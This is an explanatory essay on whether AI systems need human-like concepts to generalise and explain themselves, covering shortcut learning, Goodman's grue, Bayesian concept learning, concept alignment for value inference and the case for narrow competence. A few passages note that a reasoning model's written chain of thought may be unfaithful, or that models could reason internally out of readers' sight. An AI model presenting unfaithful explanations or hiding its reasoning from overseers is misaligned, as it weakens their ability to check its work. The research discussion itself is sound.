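# Whether AI systems need human-recognisable abstractions to generalise like people and explain their reasoning

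## The claim, the opposing view and what each predicts

Some researchers hold that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must grasp the concepts people use if it is to handle new cases as people would and explain itself in terms they can follow. A concept, or abstraction, is a way of grouping cases that ignores most of their details, such as "inside", "the top object" or "force". Other researchers hold that success at the task is enough, however the system achieves it. This disagreement matters when judging a particular system, because two systems with the same test score can treat the next case quite differently.

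In a toy experiment reported in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least two rules therefore fit every example, one based on shape and the other on location. The two rules give different answers for a star in the top left, which the location rule classifies as a moon. People typically go by shape, but the network had learned to go by location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

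Location and shape gave different answers only on the rearranged pictures, so nothing in the training pictures could have shown that the network had learned the wrong rule. The rearranged pictures were out of distribution, meaning that they differed in kind from those in training. Location was a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the examples at hand but is not the one the task was about. Shape was the rule the designers intended, though Geirhos and colleagues admit that what counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Counting white pixels would have worked in training too, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location because of its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others when the examples fit several. A convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns all over an image, could not have used this shortcut because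 of its design.

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the field for policymakers, gives the usual account of how one learns. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the network makes mistakes on the training examples, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its answers. The algorithm repeats this over a great many examples, without a programmer writing down the rule the network should follow.

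As a picture passes through an image network, each layer turns it into a new pattern of numbers, called a representation. The first layers might pick out edges, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or whole objects. Some representations may correspond to concepts that people have. Ordinary training does not require this correspondence, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, and a network can do well on its examples with features no person would think of.

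A language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting words that its developers have hidden from it. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training in writing out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps, called its "chain of thought", look like an explanation, but they may not be a faithful one, meaning one that correctly describes how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps, though they explained nothing to a reader.

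### The claim and its history

The claim in its present form comes from *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), a team led from the Santa Fe Institute. They first posted the paper in October 2025 and have since revised and retitled it. They gave AI models a set of grid puzzles called ConceptARC and asked for the rule behind each answer. The best model matched people on correct answers but stated the intended rule less often. More broadly, they argue that AI systems will have to grasp the abstractions that people understand if they are to "generalize and explain their reasoning in ways understandable to humans".

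The same sentence begins by conceding that it is sometimes desirable for an AI system to reason in ways unlike ours, for instance to discover new patterns in protein sequences. The paper's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who is the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that AlphaFold relies on very complex statistical associations that nobody can spell out, and that they seem to work. So even the claim's best-known defender does not think every AI system needs human concepts. But she does want "the right answer for the right reason" where people have to trust a system, and not only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where they can check the results.

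The ambition behind the claim is as old as the field. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name, listed forming "abstractions and concepts" among the things machines should learn to do. Mitchell has worked on the problem since the 1980s, when she and Douglas Hofstadter built Copycat, a program that solved analogies between strings of letters. (If "abc" changes to "abd", what does "pqrs" change to?)

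In her review *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) explicitly linked humanlike abstraction to reliability, using the example of a bridge. A vision system can label a photograph of the Golden Gate "a bridge", but people also understand a bridge loan and the bridge of a song, and can say what lies on each side of a bridge across the gender gap. She wrote that the lack of such abilities was "at least partly responsible" for the brittleness of AI systems, their habit of failing when a situation departs from their training. In the abstract of a talk, she went further and wrote that it can be argued that the lack of humanlike concepts is the cause. The systems of the time lacked these concepts and were brittle, but that alone does not show that supplying the concepts would fix the brittleness, or that nothing else would.

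Some of Mitchell's expectations have not held up. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), she doubted that systems trained to fill in missing words would learn to abstract, even with enough data. She also said that none of the systems she had discussed could deal with ARC, the grid puzzles on which ConceptARC builds. At the time, the best programs in a public contest had solved about 20% of its hidden tasks. Beger and colleagues report that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 later scored 88% on another set of ARC tasks.

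The claim has shifted accordingly. Its defenders used to point to puzzles that AI could not solve, but now they ask how it solves them. They rely on the distinction between performance, the score on a test, and competence, the general ability that the test is meant to measure. Beger and colleagues say they are arguing against the assumption that high performance implies high competence.

The part of the claim about explanation draws on *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), which described human concepts as mental models of the world that include knowledge of causes. Mitchell and Krakauer argued that these models let people make robust generalisations from what they know and explain their understanding to others. If people depend on such models for both, it is natural to expect a machine without them to generalise and explain badly. But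 Mitchell and Krakauer left this open, asking whether an enormous system of statistical correlations might produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, and whether it would then still make sense to call its solutions shortcuts.

### Three claims in one

The sentence from Beger and colleagues has two readings. If "in ways understandable to humans" applies to both verbs, shared concepts are essential for generalising in a way people can understand. If it applies only to "explain", they are essential for generalising at all, which is a much stronger claim. Evidence for one reading need not support the other. It helps to separate three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

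The human-likeness claim is that a system needs to share people's concepts to generalise as they do, which means treating new cases as people would after seeing the same examples. People would not always treat those cases correctly. They overgeneralise too, and *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) gives stereotyping as an example. A system that copied human generalisation perfectly would also stereotype. Buyers of some systems, such as those used in medicine, may want something better than human judgement.

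According to the reliability claim, a system needs shared concepts to generalise reliably at all. The usual evidence is examples of systems that failed to generalise. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token that appeared on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The program needed a better rule, but not necessarily a human one. A sign of pneumonia in the lung tissue that no radiologist had ever noticed could have carried over to new hospitals just as well. Both sides accept that shortcuts are dangerous, as such cases show, but the cases do not show that human concepts are the only alternative.

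The explanation claim is that a system needs shared concepts to explain its reasoning to people. Ilievski and colleagues take a middle position on where those concepts are needed. They argue that for people and AI to work well together, the system's output has to fit human concepts, but the process that led to it need not. They also say that people must be able to assess the system's answers and see the reasons behind them. A system could in principle work in its own way and translate afterwards. That may be enough if people only need to be able to follow the explanation. If the explanation must also be faithful, the translation has to reflect what the system really did, which is harder when the system's process has no counterpart in human terms.

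A human-recognisable abstraction is one that people already use, or could learn and apply once someone showed it to them. This broad definition makes it hard to tell in practice which abstractions qualify. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles built around notions such as "inside and outside" and found that the models' representations grouped them mainly by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, rather than by these notions. Yet anyone would recognise "recolour" or "remove" as a concept, so the models had still organised the puzzles in a human-recognisable way, though not the one the designers had in mind.

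### The case for narrow competence, in brief

Narrow competence is reliable success at a defined task, whatever concepts or methods produce it. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give a careful defence of taking it at face value. They define competence, without reference to humans, as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, they say, even if its procedure differs from ours, whereas a giant table of memorised sums cannot, because it is no help with a sum it does not contain. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method lacks generality just because people do not use it. They are writing about how to judge models, and take no side on whether developers should make them humanlike. Sébastien Bubeck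 of OpenAI made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, saying that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power have won by a large margin, and that building in human knowledge helps in the short term but later holds progress back. This is an argument against programming human concepts in by hand, but it leaves open whether a system that learns from data would do better if it ended up with human concepts anyway.

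### What each view predicts

Many results fail to separate the two views because the views share many predictions. Both expect a system that relies on a shortcut to fail when the shortcut stops working. A failure on a changed task is therefore weak evidence for the reliability claim unless the missing human concept explains the failure. Millière and Rathkopf warn that a model can fail for an incidental reason, such as a new version of a puzzle requiring counting, which the model does badly. A system that uses an unfamiliar method and still works when the task changes is more informative. If such systems are common, the reliability claim is doubtful, though the human-likeness claim could still be true.

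Testing the effect of adding a concept also requires a fair comparison. Almost any extra training may help a little, so the gain has to be larger than the same amount of ordinary training would bring. Explanations should be judged by what they help people do, such as predict the system's next answer or catch its mistakes. Whether people find them convincing is a poor substitute, since a fluent explanation can be convincing but false.

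| What researchers do | If shared concepts are needed | If narrow competence is enough | Claim at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the task: keep the intended rule, change the surface details | Systems without the human concept fail on changes that people hardly notice; systems with it keep working and make errors more like people's | Any sufficiently general method keeps working, including methods that people do not use | Human-likeness and reliability |
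| Add a human concept to a system, or remove one | Adding it improves results on new kinds of cases by more than equal ordinary training does; removing it damages them | Adding it brings no more than equal ordinary training does; after a removal, the system can succeed by another route | Reliability, and human-likeness where the measure is agreement with people |
| Let people use the system's explanations | People predict the system and catch its errors better when the explanation uses concepts that the system itself relies on | People do as well with a translation made afterwards, or simply by checking the answer | Explanation |

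## How a learner's concepts decide what it does with new cases

The examples used to train the network that sorted stars and moons by their location fit two rules equally well. Philosophers knew of this problem before anyone trained a neural network. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why people who have seen many green emeralds expect the next one to be green. He invented the word "grue" to show that the greenness of every emerald so far does not fully explain this expectation.

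The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before a certain future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first statement implies that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

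Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as a trick just because its definition mentions a time and the meaning of "green" does not. He added a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time. Since each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, we can't use logic or grammar to tell which words are fit for prediction.

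Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. This describes how people choose between the words but doesn't prove that they choose rightly. It also makes the choice depend on past use, so a learner with a different history could look at the same emeralds and expect a blue one.

### No free lunch

Wolpert (1996) gave the same worry a mathematical form in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showing that no learning method beats any other on unseen cases when performance is averaged over all possible problems. This is one of several results known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

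*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows why with a small example. A learner has to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three features: whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose the learner has tried six of them and knows which were tasty. There are four possibilities for the other two: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both bowls in one possibility, right about one bowl in two, and wrong about both in the last. Averaged over these possibilities, its error is one half, the same as for a coin toss. This is true whether the learner extends the pattern in the first six bowls or always predicts the opposite.

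Much of the debate has been about how seriously to take this absurd-sounding conclusion. The average gives equal weight to every possible world, including those in which the bowls already eaten have nothing to do with the bowls to come. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they reject the slogan that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Wolpert does not claim that the world is like this either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he described the equal weighting as a tool for proving things about more realistic cases. He wrote that a learner generalises well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it is actually used on.

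Both sides can agree that a learner working from data alone must have an inductive bias, or it has no grounds for preferring one prediction about a new case to another. The theorem does not establish whose bias that should be. The learner needs a bias that suits the problem if it is to generalise correctly, and one that leads to the same choices people make if it is to generalise as they do. These can be the same bias, and usually are in puzzles that people made for other people, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

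### The number game

The effect of a bias is easiest to see when the bias is expressed in numbers. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum described a game in which a computer program produces numbers between 1 and 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees a few of them, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and has to guess which other numbers the program would produce. Most people think of powers of two and expect 32. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, worked through this case and showed that the reason is less simple than it looks.

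The calculation begins with how well each candidate rule explains the examples. Suppose the program picks at random from the numbers that fit its rule, and may pick the same number twice. There are six powers of two in the range (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so each has a 1/6 chance of being picked, and the probability of getting these four examples in a row is (1/6)⁴, or about 0.00077. Statisticians call this the likelihood of the rule. The rule "even numbers" also fits all four examples, but it covers 50 numbers, so its likelihood is (1/50)⁴, or 0.00000016, almost 5,000 times smaller. If that were the rule, it would be a strange coincidence that only powers of two had turned up. This preference for the smallest rule that covers the examples is called the size principle.

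The rule "powers of two except 32" has five members, so its likelihood is (1/5)⁴, which is 1/625 or 0.0016. That is 1,296/625, or about 2.07 times, the likelihood of the natural rule. The odd rule fits the evidence better because it excludes 32, which has not appeared among the examples, so studying the examples more carefully will not rule it out.

The prior, which is the probability that the learner gives each rule before seeing any examples, gets rid of it. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the learner multiplies each rule's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total of these products so that the results, called posterior probabilities, add up to 1. The probability that 32 belongs is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the rules that include it.

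Equal priors cancel out, so only the likelihoods matter, and these add up to about 0.00237. "Powers of two" contributes 0.00077 of this and "even numbers" almost nothing, so the probability of 32 is 0.00077/0.00237, or about 0.33. Suppose instead that a learner gives the natural rule, "powers of two", a prior 100 times higher than that of the strange rule. Its weight is then 0.077, against 0.0016 for the strange rule, and the probability of 32 rises to 0.077/(0.077 + 0.0016), or about 0.98.

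| Rule | Members | Likelihood | Posterior with equal priors | Posterior when the odd rule's prior is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 0.00077 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.00000016 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 0.0016 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| **Probability that 32 belongs** | | | **0.33** | **0.98** |

The two learners saw the same numbers and did the same arithmetic correctly, but one expects 32 and the other does not. They differ only in which concepts they found natural to begin with.

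More evidence can sometimes overrule a prior. Each further example that is not 32 favours the rule that excludes 32 by a factor of 6/5, so 26 examples in all without a 32 would outweigh prior odds of 100 to 1 against that rule. But emeralds examined before *t* can't favour either "green" or "grue", however many there are. Real shortcuts can have the same problem, and a million more pictures of stars and moons in the same layout would have made no difference.

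A learner in this game with no preferences would give the same prior to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of numbers between 1 and 100. After the four examples, it would judge 32, 33 and 99 equally likely to belong to the set, at a little under one half. The size principle would still apply, but it would not favour 32 over 33, because for every set that contains one of them there is a set of the same size that contains the other. Murphy makes the general point that a learner cannot generalise from limited data unless something restricts or ranks the rules it considers.

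The learner's bias comes from its assumption about how examples are chosen as well as from its prior. The size principle assumes that the program draws its examples from inside the rule. If someone had picked the numbers for other reasons and the program had only confirmed that they fitted, every rule that covers the examples would have the same likelihood. Murphy works through this case with three rules (powers of two, even numbers and all numbers) and equal priors. The learner would give 88 a probability of 2/3 and 87 a probability of 1/3, and these probabilities would stay the same however many powers of two it saw.

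Background knowledge also affects how people generalise. In another of Murphy's examples, the numbers are 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. Someone who thinks an arithmetic rule produced them will think 400 likely and 1183 unlikely, while someone told that they are healthy cholesterol levels will think the reverse.

Tenenbaum tried the game on eight people, and his model's predictions were close to their answers (R² = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit). After one example, people guessed a spread of numbers that resembled it in different ways, and after four they followed a rule. The model does the same because it averages over all the rules that still fit the examples, and fewer rules fit as examples are added. According to Murphy, the full model had 40 arithmetic rules and 5,050 ranges such as "20 to 30". Tenenbaum derived this list from data on which numbers people find similar, and he set the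 weight of the arithmetic rules by hand. His model shows that a prior of this kind reproduces people's answers, but the fit is weaker evidence about where human concepts come from, because people's judgements helped to supply the prior.

### From concepts to values

Inferring what people want from what they do is a similar problem, with goals in place of rules. It is important for AI safety because one way to make a system serve people's values is to let it infer those values from their behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act from rewards, whereas the inverse version infers from actions the rewards that would explain them. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when the observer assumes that the person sees the situation the same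 way the observer does.

They describe a task by its possible states, the actions available in each, and two functions. The reward function *R* says how much the person values taking an action in a state. The transition function *T* says where each action leads. The observer watches a path, written ζ, which is a list of states and actions, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

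To get the likelihood P(ζ | R), the observer takes each step in the path, works out how probable that step would be for someone who wanted *R* and planned well, and multiplies these probabilities together. The trouble lies in "planned well". The standard method assumes that the person plans with the true *T*. Real people leave things out, either because they do not know about them or because it takes less effort. Rane and colleagues call the person's simplified picture a construal and write it as T̃. Their observer infers the goal and the construal together:

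P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

Each step's probability now comes from a planner who wants *R* and believes that the world works as T̃ describes.

In their example, a woman called Alice wants coffee. She much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food place, but she can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. A simplified calculation shows how the two observers would respond. Alice may prefer either shop and may or may not know that the building is unlocked, which gives four combinations. If these have equal priors and she always goes to her favourite when she thinks she can reach it, her trip rules out only the combination in which she prefers the bakery and knows the way. She prefers the bakery in one of the remaining three, so the joint observer gives that preference a probability of 1/3. The standard observer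 assumes that she knows the way and concludes that she prefers fast food.

Suppose she later walks past a branch of the bakery that opens onto the street, and goes in. The joint observer is left with only one explanation, that she prefers the bakery and did not know about the unlocked building. The standard observer cannot explain both trips by any one preference, so it has to treat one of them as a mistake, and whichever shop she visits more often will look like her favourite.

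Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much the standard observer can lose. The gap in value between what the two observers would go on to do is at most

γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃)

where |R|max is the size of the largest reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9 the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, and at γ = 0.99 it is 9,900. When the distant future matters a great deal, even a small misunderstanding about how the person sees the world could in the worst case be very costly. The formula does not say how costly it usually is.

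To test whether the problem arises in practice, the researchers built three small mazes. Each had a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks, some with light blue notches that a walker could pass through. Simulated walkers preferred either pink or yellow, and either understood the notches or treated the whole block as a wall. In the difficult case, a walker that preferred pink but ignored the notches could reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard observer confidently concluded that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint observer correctly identified its preference for pink. When the walkers understood the notches, the two observers did about equally well.

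The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked them what each walker preferred and whether the walker had realised that the notches were open. In the difficult case 70% got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint observer and at 0.757 with those of the standard one. These correlations rest on only four cases, so they are weak evidence that people reason as the joint model does. The instructions had told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and would always pick their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can take inattention into account when told it is possible, but not how often they would think of it unprompted.

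Whether concept alignment is a "prerequisite" for value alignment, as the paper's title says, depends on what alignment means. The successful observer represented both the notches in the maze and the possibility that the walker did not know about them. This supports the claim that a system must be able to represent people's concepts, but not the stronger claim that it must think in them. Rane and colleagues admit that they gave the observer a lot of help, since they knew in advance which feature people might overlook and wrote it into the model. That would be harder to do for a real street, which has countless such features.

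A later paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), went further and argued that AI systems should understand the world in terms of the same concepts as people before anyone tries to align their values. In one of its examples, a young child sees juice go from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one and believes that there is now more of it. The child and an adult may find it hard to agree on a fair share because the child lacks the concept of volume. But an adult who knows that children judge quantity by height can predict exactly what the child will say without giving up the concept of volume. The adult does need some grasp of height, because an observer that could not represent it would never consider the right explanation, however good its arithmetic.

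The same paper uses a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine to show that sharing words does not guarantee sharing concepts. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", a stage in a rabbit's life, or a part still attached to a rabbit, and every occasion that fits one meaning fits the others. A system could likewise use a word such as "harm" or "consent" correctly in every conversation so far and still apply it differently from people in a case nobody has discussed.

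### The same choices by other means

In the calculation above, the predictions depend only on how much weight each rule gets. Any device that produces the same weights will make the same predictions, whether or not it contains anything one could identify as the concept "powers of two". The number game and the maze therefore don't show what has to be inside the learner. The theory requires only that the learner's prior match people's in its effects.

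Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) showed directly, in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, that two systems that work in entirely different ways can generalise almost identically. They used a version of Tenenbaum's model with 5,084 rules, written out one by one, to generate 100,000 made-up rounds of the game. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to give the right answers. The network was never given the list of rules, but on 51 test sets of numbers its predictions correlated with the original model's at 0.997.

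The demonstration does not quite prove that human concepts are dispensable inside the machine. When Lake and colleagues examined the network's representations, they found that it had grouped the number sets by type of rule, such as powers, multiples, evens and odds, although nobody had given it those labels. Perhaps a network that copies human-like choices closely enough ends up with something like the concepts behind them. All its training data came from those concepts, though, so the result says little about networks that learn from the world at large. (The natural abstraction hypothesis makes the bolder guess that many different learners will arrive at the same concepts because the world favours them.)

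If only effects matter, a system's prior should show in its answers. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, 255 sets of numbers from an earlier study of people and asked it whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged with each set. They measured how far its answers and people's answers were from those of a Bayesian model like Tenenbaum's, where 0 means identical. People scored 0.36 and o1-mini 0.56. Most of the difference came from sets with a single example. People who saw only the number 10 also accepted some of its neighbours and some other multiples of 5 or 10, but o1-mini mostly accepted only 10. With four examples, o1-mini came about as close to the Bayesian model as people did.

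Bazigaran and Sohn also fitted simpler versions of the model. The one that described o1-mini best has no prior and favours the smallest rule that covers the examples. It described people worst of all the versions they tried. So o1-mini behaved rather like the learner in the table that uses only the likelihoods, which would have been hard to guess from its score on an arithmetic test.

A language model's prior can also change while its weights stay the same. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested five models and found no strong sign of the size principle when the prompt contained only the question. Given 93, 43, 83 and 53, people favour "ends in 3" over "odd numbers", but OpenAI's GPT-4o did not. When the researchers added a list of each number's properties to the prompt, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square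 and a power of 2, GPT-4o's answers came very close to people's. Ignorance of the properties did not seem to explain the earlier failure, since the models' knowledge of them was unrelated to their performance. GPT-4o apparently had the concepts but did not apply them until the prompt mentioned them.

Both groups worked with models from 2024 or earlier, which much stronger ones have since replaced, but their method is still useful. Researchers can estimate a system's bias from the outside by giving it examples that fit several rules and seeing how it handles new cases. A more recent technique, the inductive bias probe, uses the same idea.

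### People are not ideal learners either

People's judgements only partly match those of the Bayesian model with sensible concepts that has stood in for them so far. Lake and colleagues trained their network to imitate the Bayesian model, then trained it further on human answers to 178 sets of numbers. On the test sets, the network's predictions then correlated with people's at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model.

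People and the ideal learner generalise differently from one of the test sets, 66 and 78. The range contains 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers, so the size principle favours "multiples of 6" by (50/16)², or about 10 to 1. The Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. People largely miss the multiples of 6, and their answers, like those of the retrained network, look more like "even numbers". In Bazigaran and Sohn's study, too, the model fitted people slightly better without the size principle than with it, with a distance of 0.33 against 0.36.

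We can't say people are wrong about 66 and 78, because both rules fit and the program's rule is hidden. Lake and colleagues also used data from a study that did have right answers, in which people learned 108 rules about coloured shapes from labelled examples, with feedback after each set. People were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for always answering "no". When the rule was "the largest blue object in the set", some people also accepted smaller blue objects, apparently because they were drawn to the simpler rule "blue".

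In a review of the psychology, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) found that people typically prefer simple rules, even where those rules do badly. For example, people treat a curved relationship between two quantities as a straight line. In one experiment, about a third of participants relied on a simple rule to sort categories that no simple rule could capture. Practice on one memory task also often brings no improvement on a very similar one. Thalmann and Schulz attribute much of this to limited processing capacity, which forces people to guess early on which few features matter. A neural network can track many features at once. Some human concepts may be good compromises for a mind with limited attention, and a machine without that limit has no obvious need for them.

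People also don't share a single prior that a system could copy, so anyone who calls a system's generalisation human-like has to say which people it resembles. According to Thalmann and Schulz, small changes in the instructions can alter how people understand a task, and individuals differ in which features they consider relevant. In another dataset that Lake and colleagues used, people aged 18 to 21 sorted objects correctly 78.6% of the time, compared with 65.9% for people aged 60 to 87. Lake and colleagues had to give their network a separate setting for each age group to reproduce this difference. Murphy's child and mathematics professor would also disagree about many sets of numbers.

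Thalmann and Schulz describe a 2014 experiment in which researchers trained people and rats to sort stimuli into two categories. In one version a simple rule was enough, and in the other the learner had to weigh two features together. With enough training, people and rats learned both versions equally well. When tested on new stimuli in the version without a simple rule, the rats did about as well as they had in training, while people did much worse. An AI system that approached this version as the rats did would have sorted the new stimuli more accurately than people, but its generalisation would have been less human-like.

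## Deciding whether a use calls for human concepts

A learner can sometimes do better by generalising differently from people. The rats did so on the new stimuli. AI research has many similar examples, and the case for narrow competence is based on them.

### The bitter lesson

The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to give their programs a human understanding of the game. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton writes that they "were not good losers" and complained that brute force was not how people played. He finds the same pattern in Go, where programs became far stronger once they combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal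 tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computing power, which favours methods that can use more of it.

Language technology followed the same course. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how programs in the 1960s and 1970s relied on hand-written grammar rules. One of them, LUNAR, answered questions about the moon rocks from Apollo 11. Such rules were laborious to write and often failed when people phrased things differently. Language models have since taken over almost the whole field. Yet Millière reviews growing evidence that these models learn the hierarchical structure of sentences, which linguists had been trying to write down for machines. This human concept seems to have been useful, but the models did better by learning it than earlier programs did by having it built in.

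This fits Sutton's stated aim of building systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". He doesn't rule out every built-in preference. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, the design that would have kept the star-and-moon network from relying on location.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that language-model research still relies too heavily on human-like methods. For example, models usually read text in chunks that resemble words or parts of words, which makes them sensitive to spelling mistakes. Models that read raw bytes have shown promise in overcoming this. Models could also work through problems in their internal representations instead of putting each step into words. That might improve their answers, but people would lose the written steps, which explain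 the reasoning, though imperfectly. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend pursuing human-like and other methods side by side.

### Proteins, aspirin and lithium

Even defenders of human concepts concede that protein-structure prediction does not call for them. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to find in the laboratory. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the test structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold's designers did give it some human knowledge, including comparisons of related proteins from different species, so it did not learn entirely from scratch.

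AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, which helps biologists decide what to check. But its success depends partly on new proteins resembling known ones. In 2025 Masters, Mahmoud and Lill altered the pocket where a small molecule binds to a protein so that the molecule should no longer have fitted or stayed there. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often put it there anyway, though a chemist who thought in terms of forces would have expected the change to matter. The programs seem to have learned which arrangements are common in known structures without fully learning the physics that produces them.

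Doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot fully explain why lithium steadies people's moods. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses these examples to argue that careful proof of accuracy matters more than an explanation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which advises doctors against straightforward use of black-box systems, treats this as the best objection to its own position. *The Deception of Certainty* sets out a less familiar half of London's argument. Some treatments rested on convincing causal theories that later proved wrong, so rigorous findings about what works can be more reliable than theories about why it works. On this view, an explanation in human concepts may give doctors unwarranted confidence.

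The comparison with drugs is weaker in two respects. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a program's accuracy can depend on the scanner, the patients and the way staff keep records. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, while a test on stored records measures only whether the program gave the right answer. Doctors must then act on that answer, and a slightly less accurate system could do more good if doctors interpreted its answers better.

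*“Just” accuracy?* raises a further objection, arguing that procedural fairness requires an explanation when AI helps to allocate medical resources. Someone refused a bed or an organ has an interest in knowing why, even if the decision was correct. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications from six years and found neither a consensus on whether explainability is necessary nor a trend towards one.

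### Mechanistic chauvinism

The chess researchers' complaint is an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method cannot be general if people do not use it. Millière and Rathkopf sum up this assumption as "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds". Researchers can test whether a method is general without asking whether people use it.

Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point for deciding what to look for, but not as a standard that a system must match to count as competent. They expect that some readers may object that human thinking is the obvious standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and language models learn from text that people wrote.

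Defenders of human concepts can accept all this and still ask how anyone would know that an unfamiliar method is general. When a student passes a good exam, we infer that she understands the subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways and examiners write questions to catch those mistakes. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that this inference fails for a machine that misunderstands in ways no person would, because it could answer all those questions correctly and still have the wrong concept.

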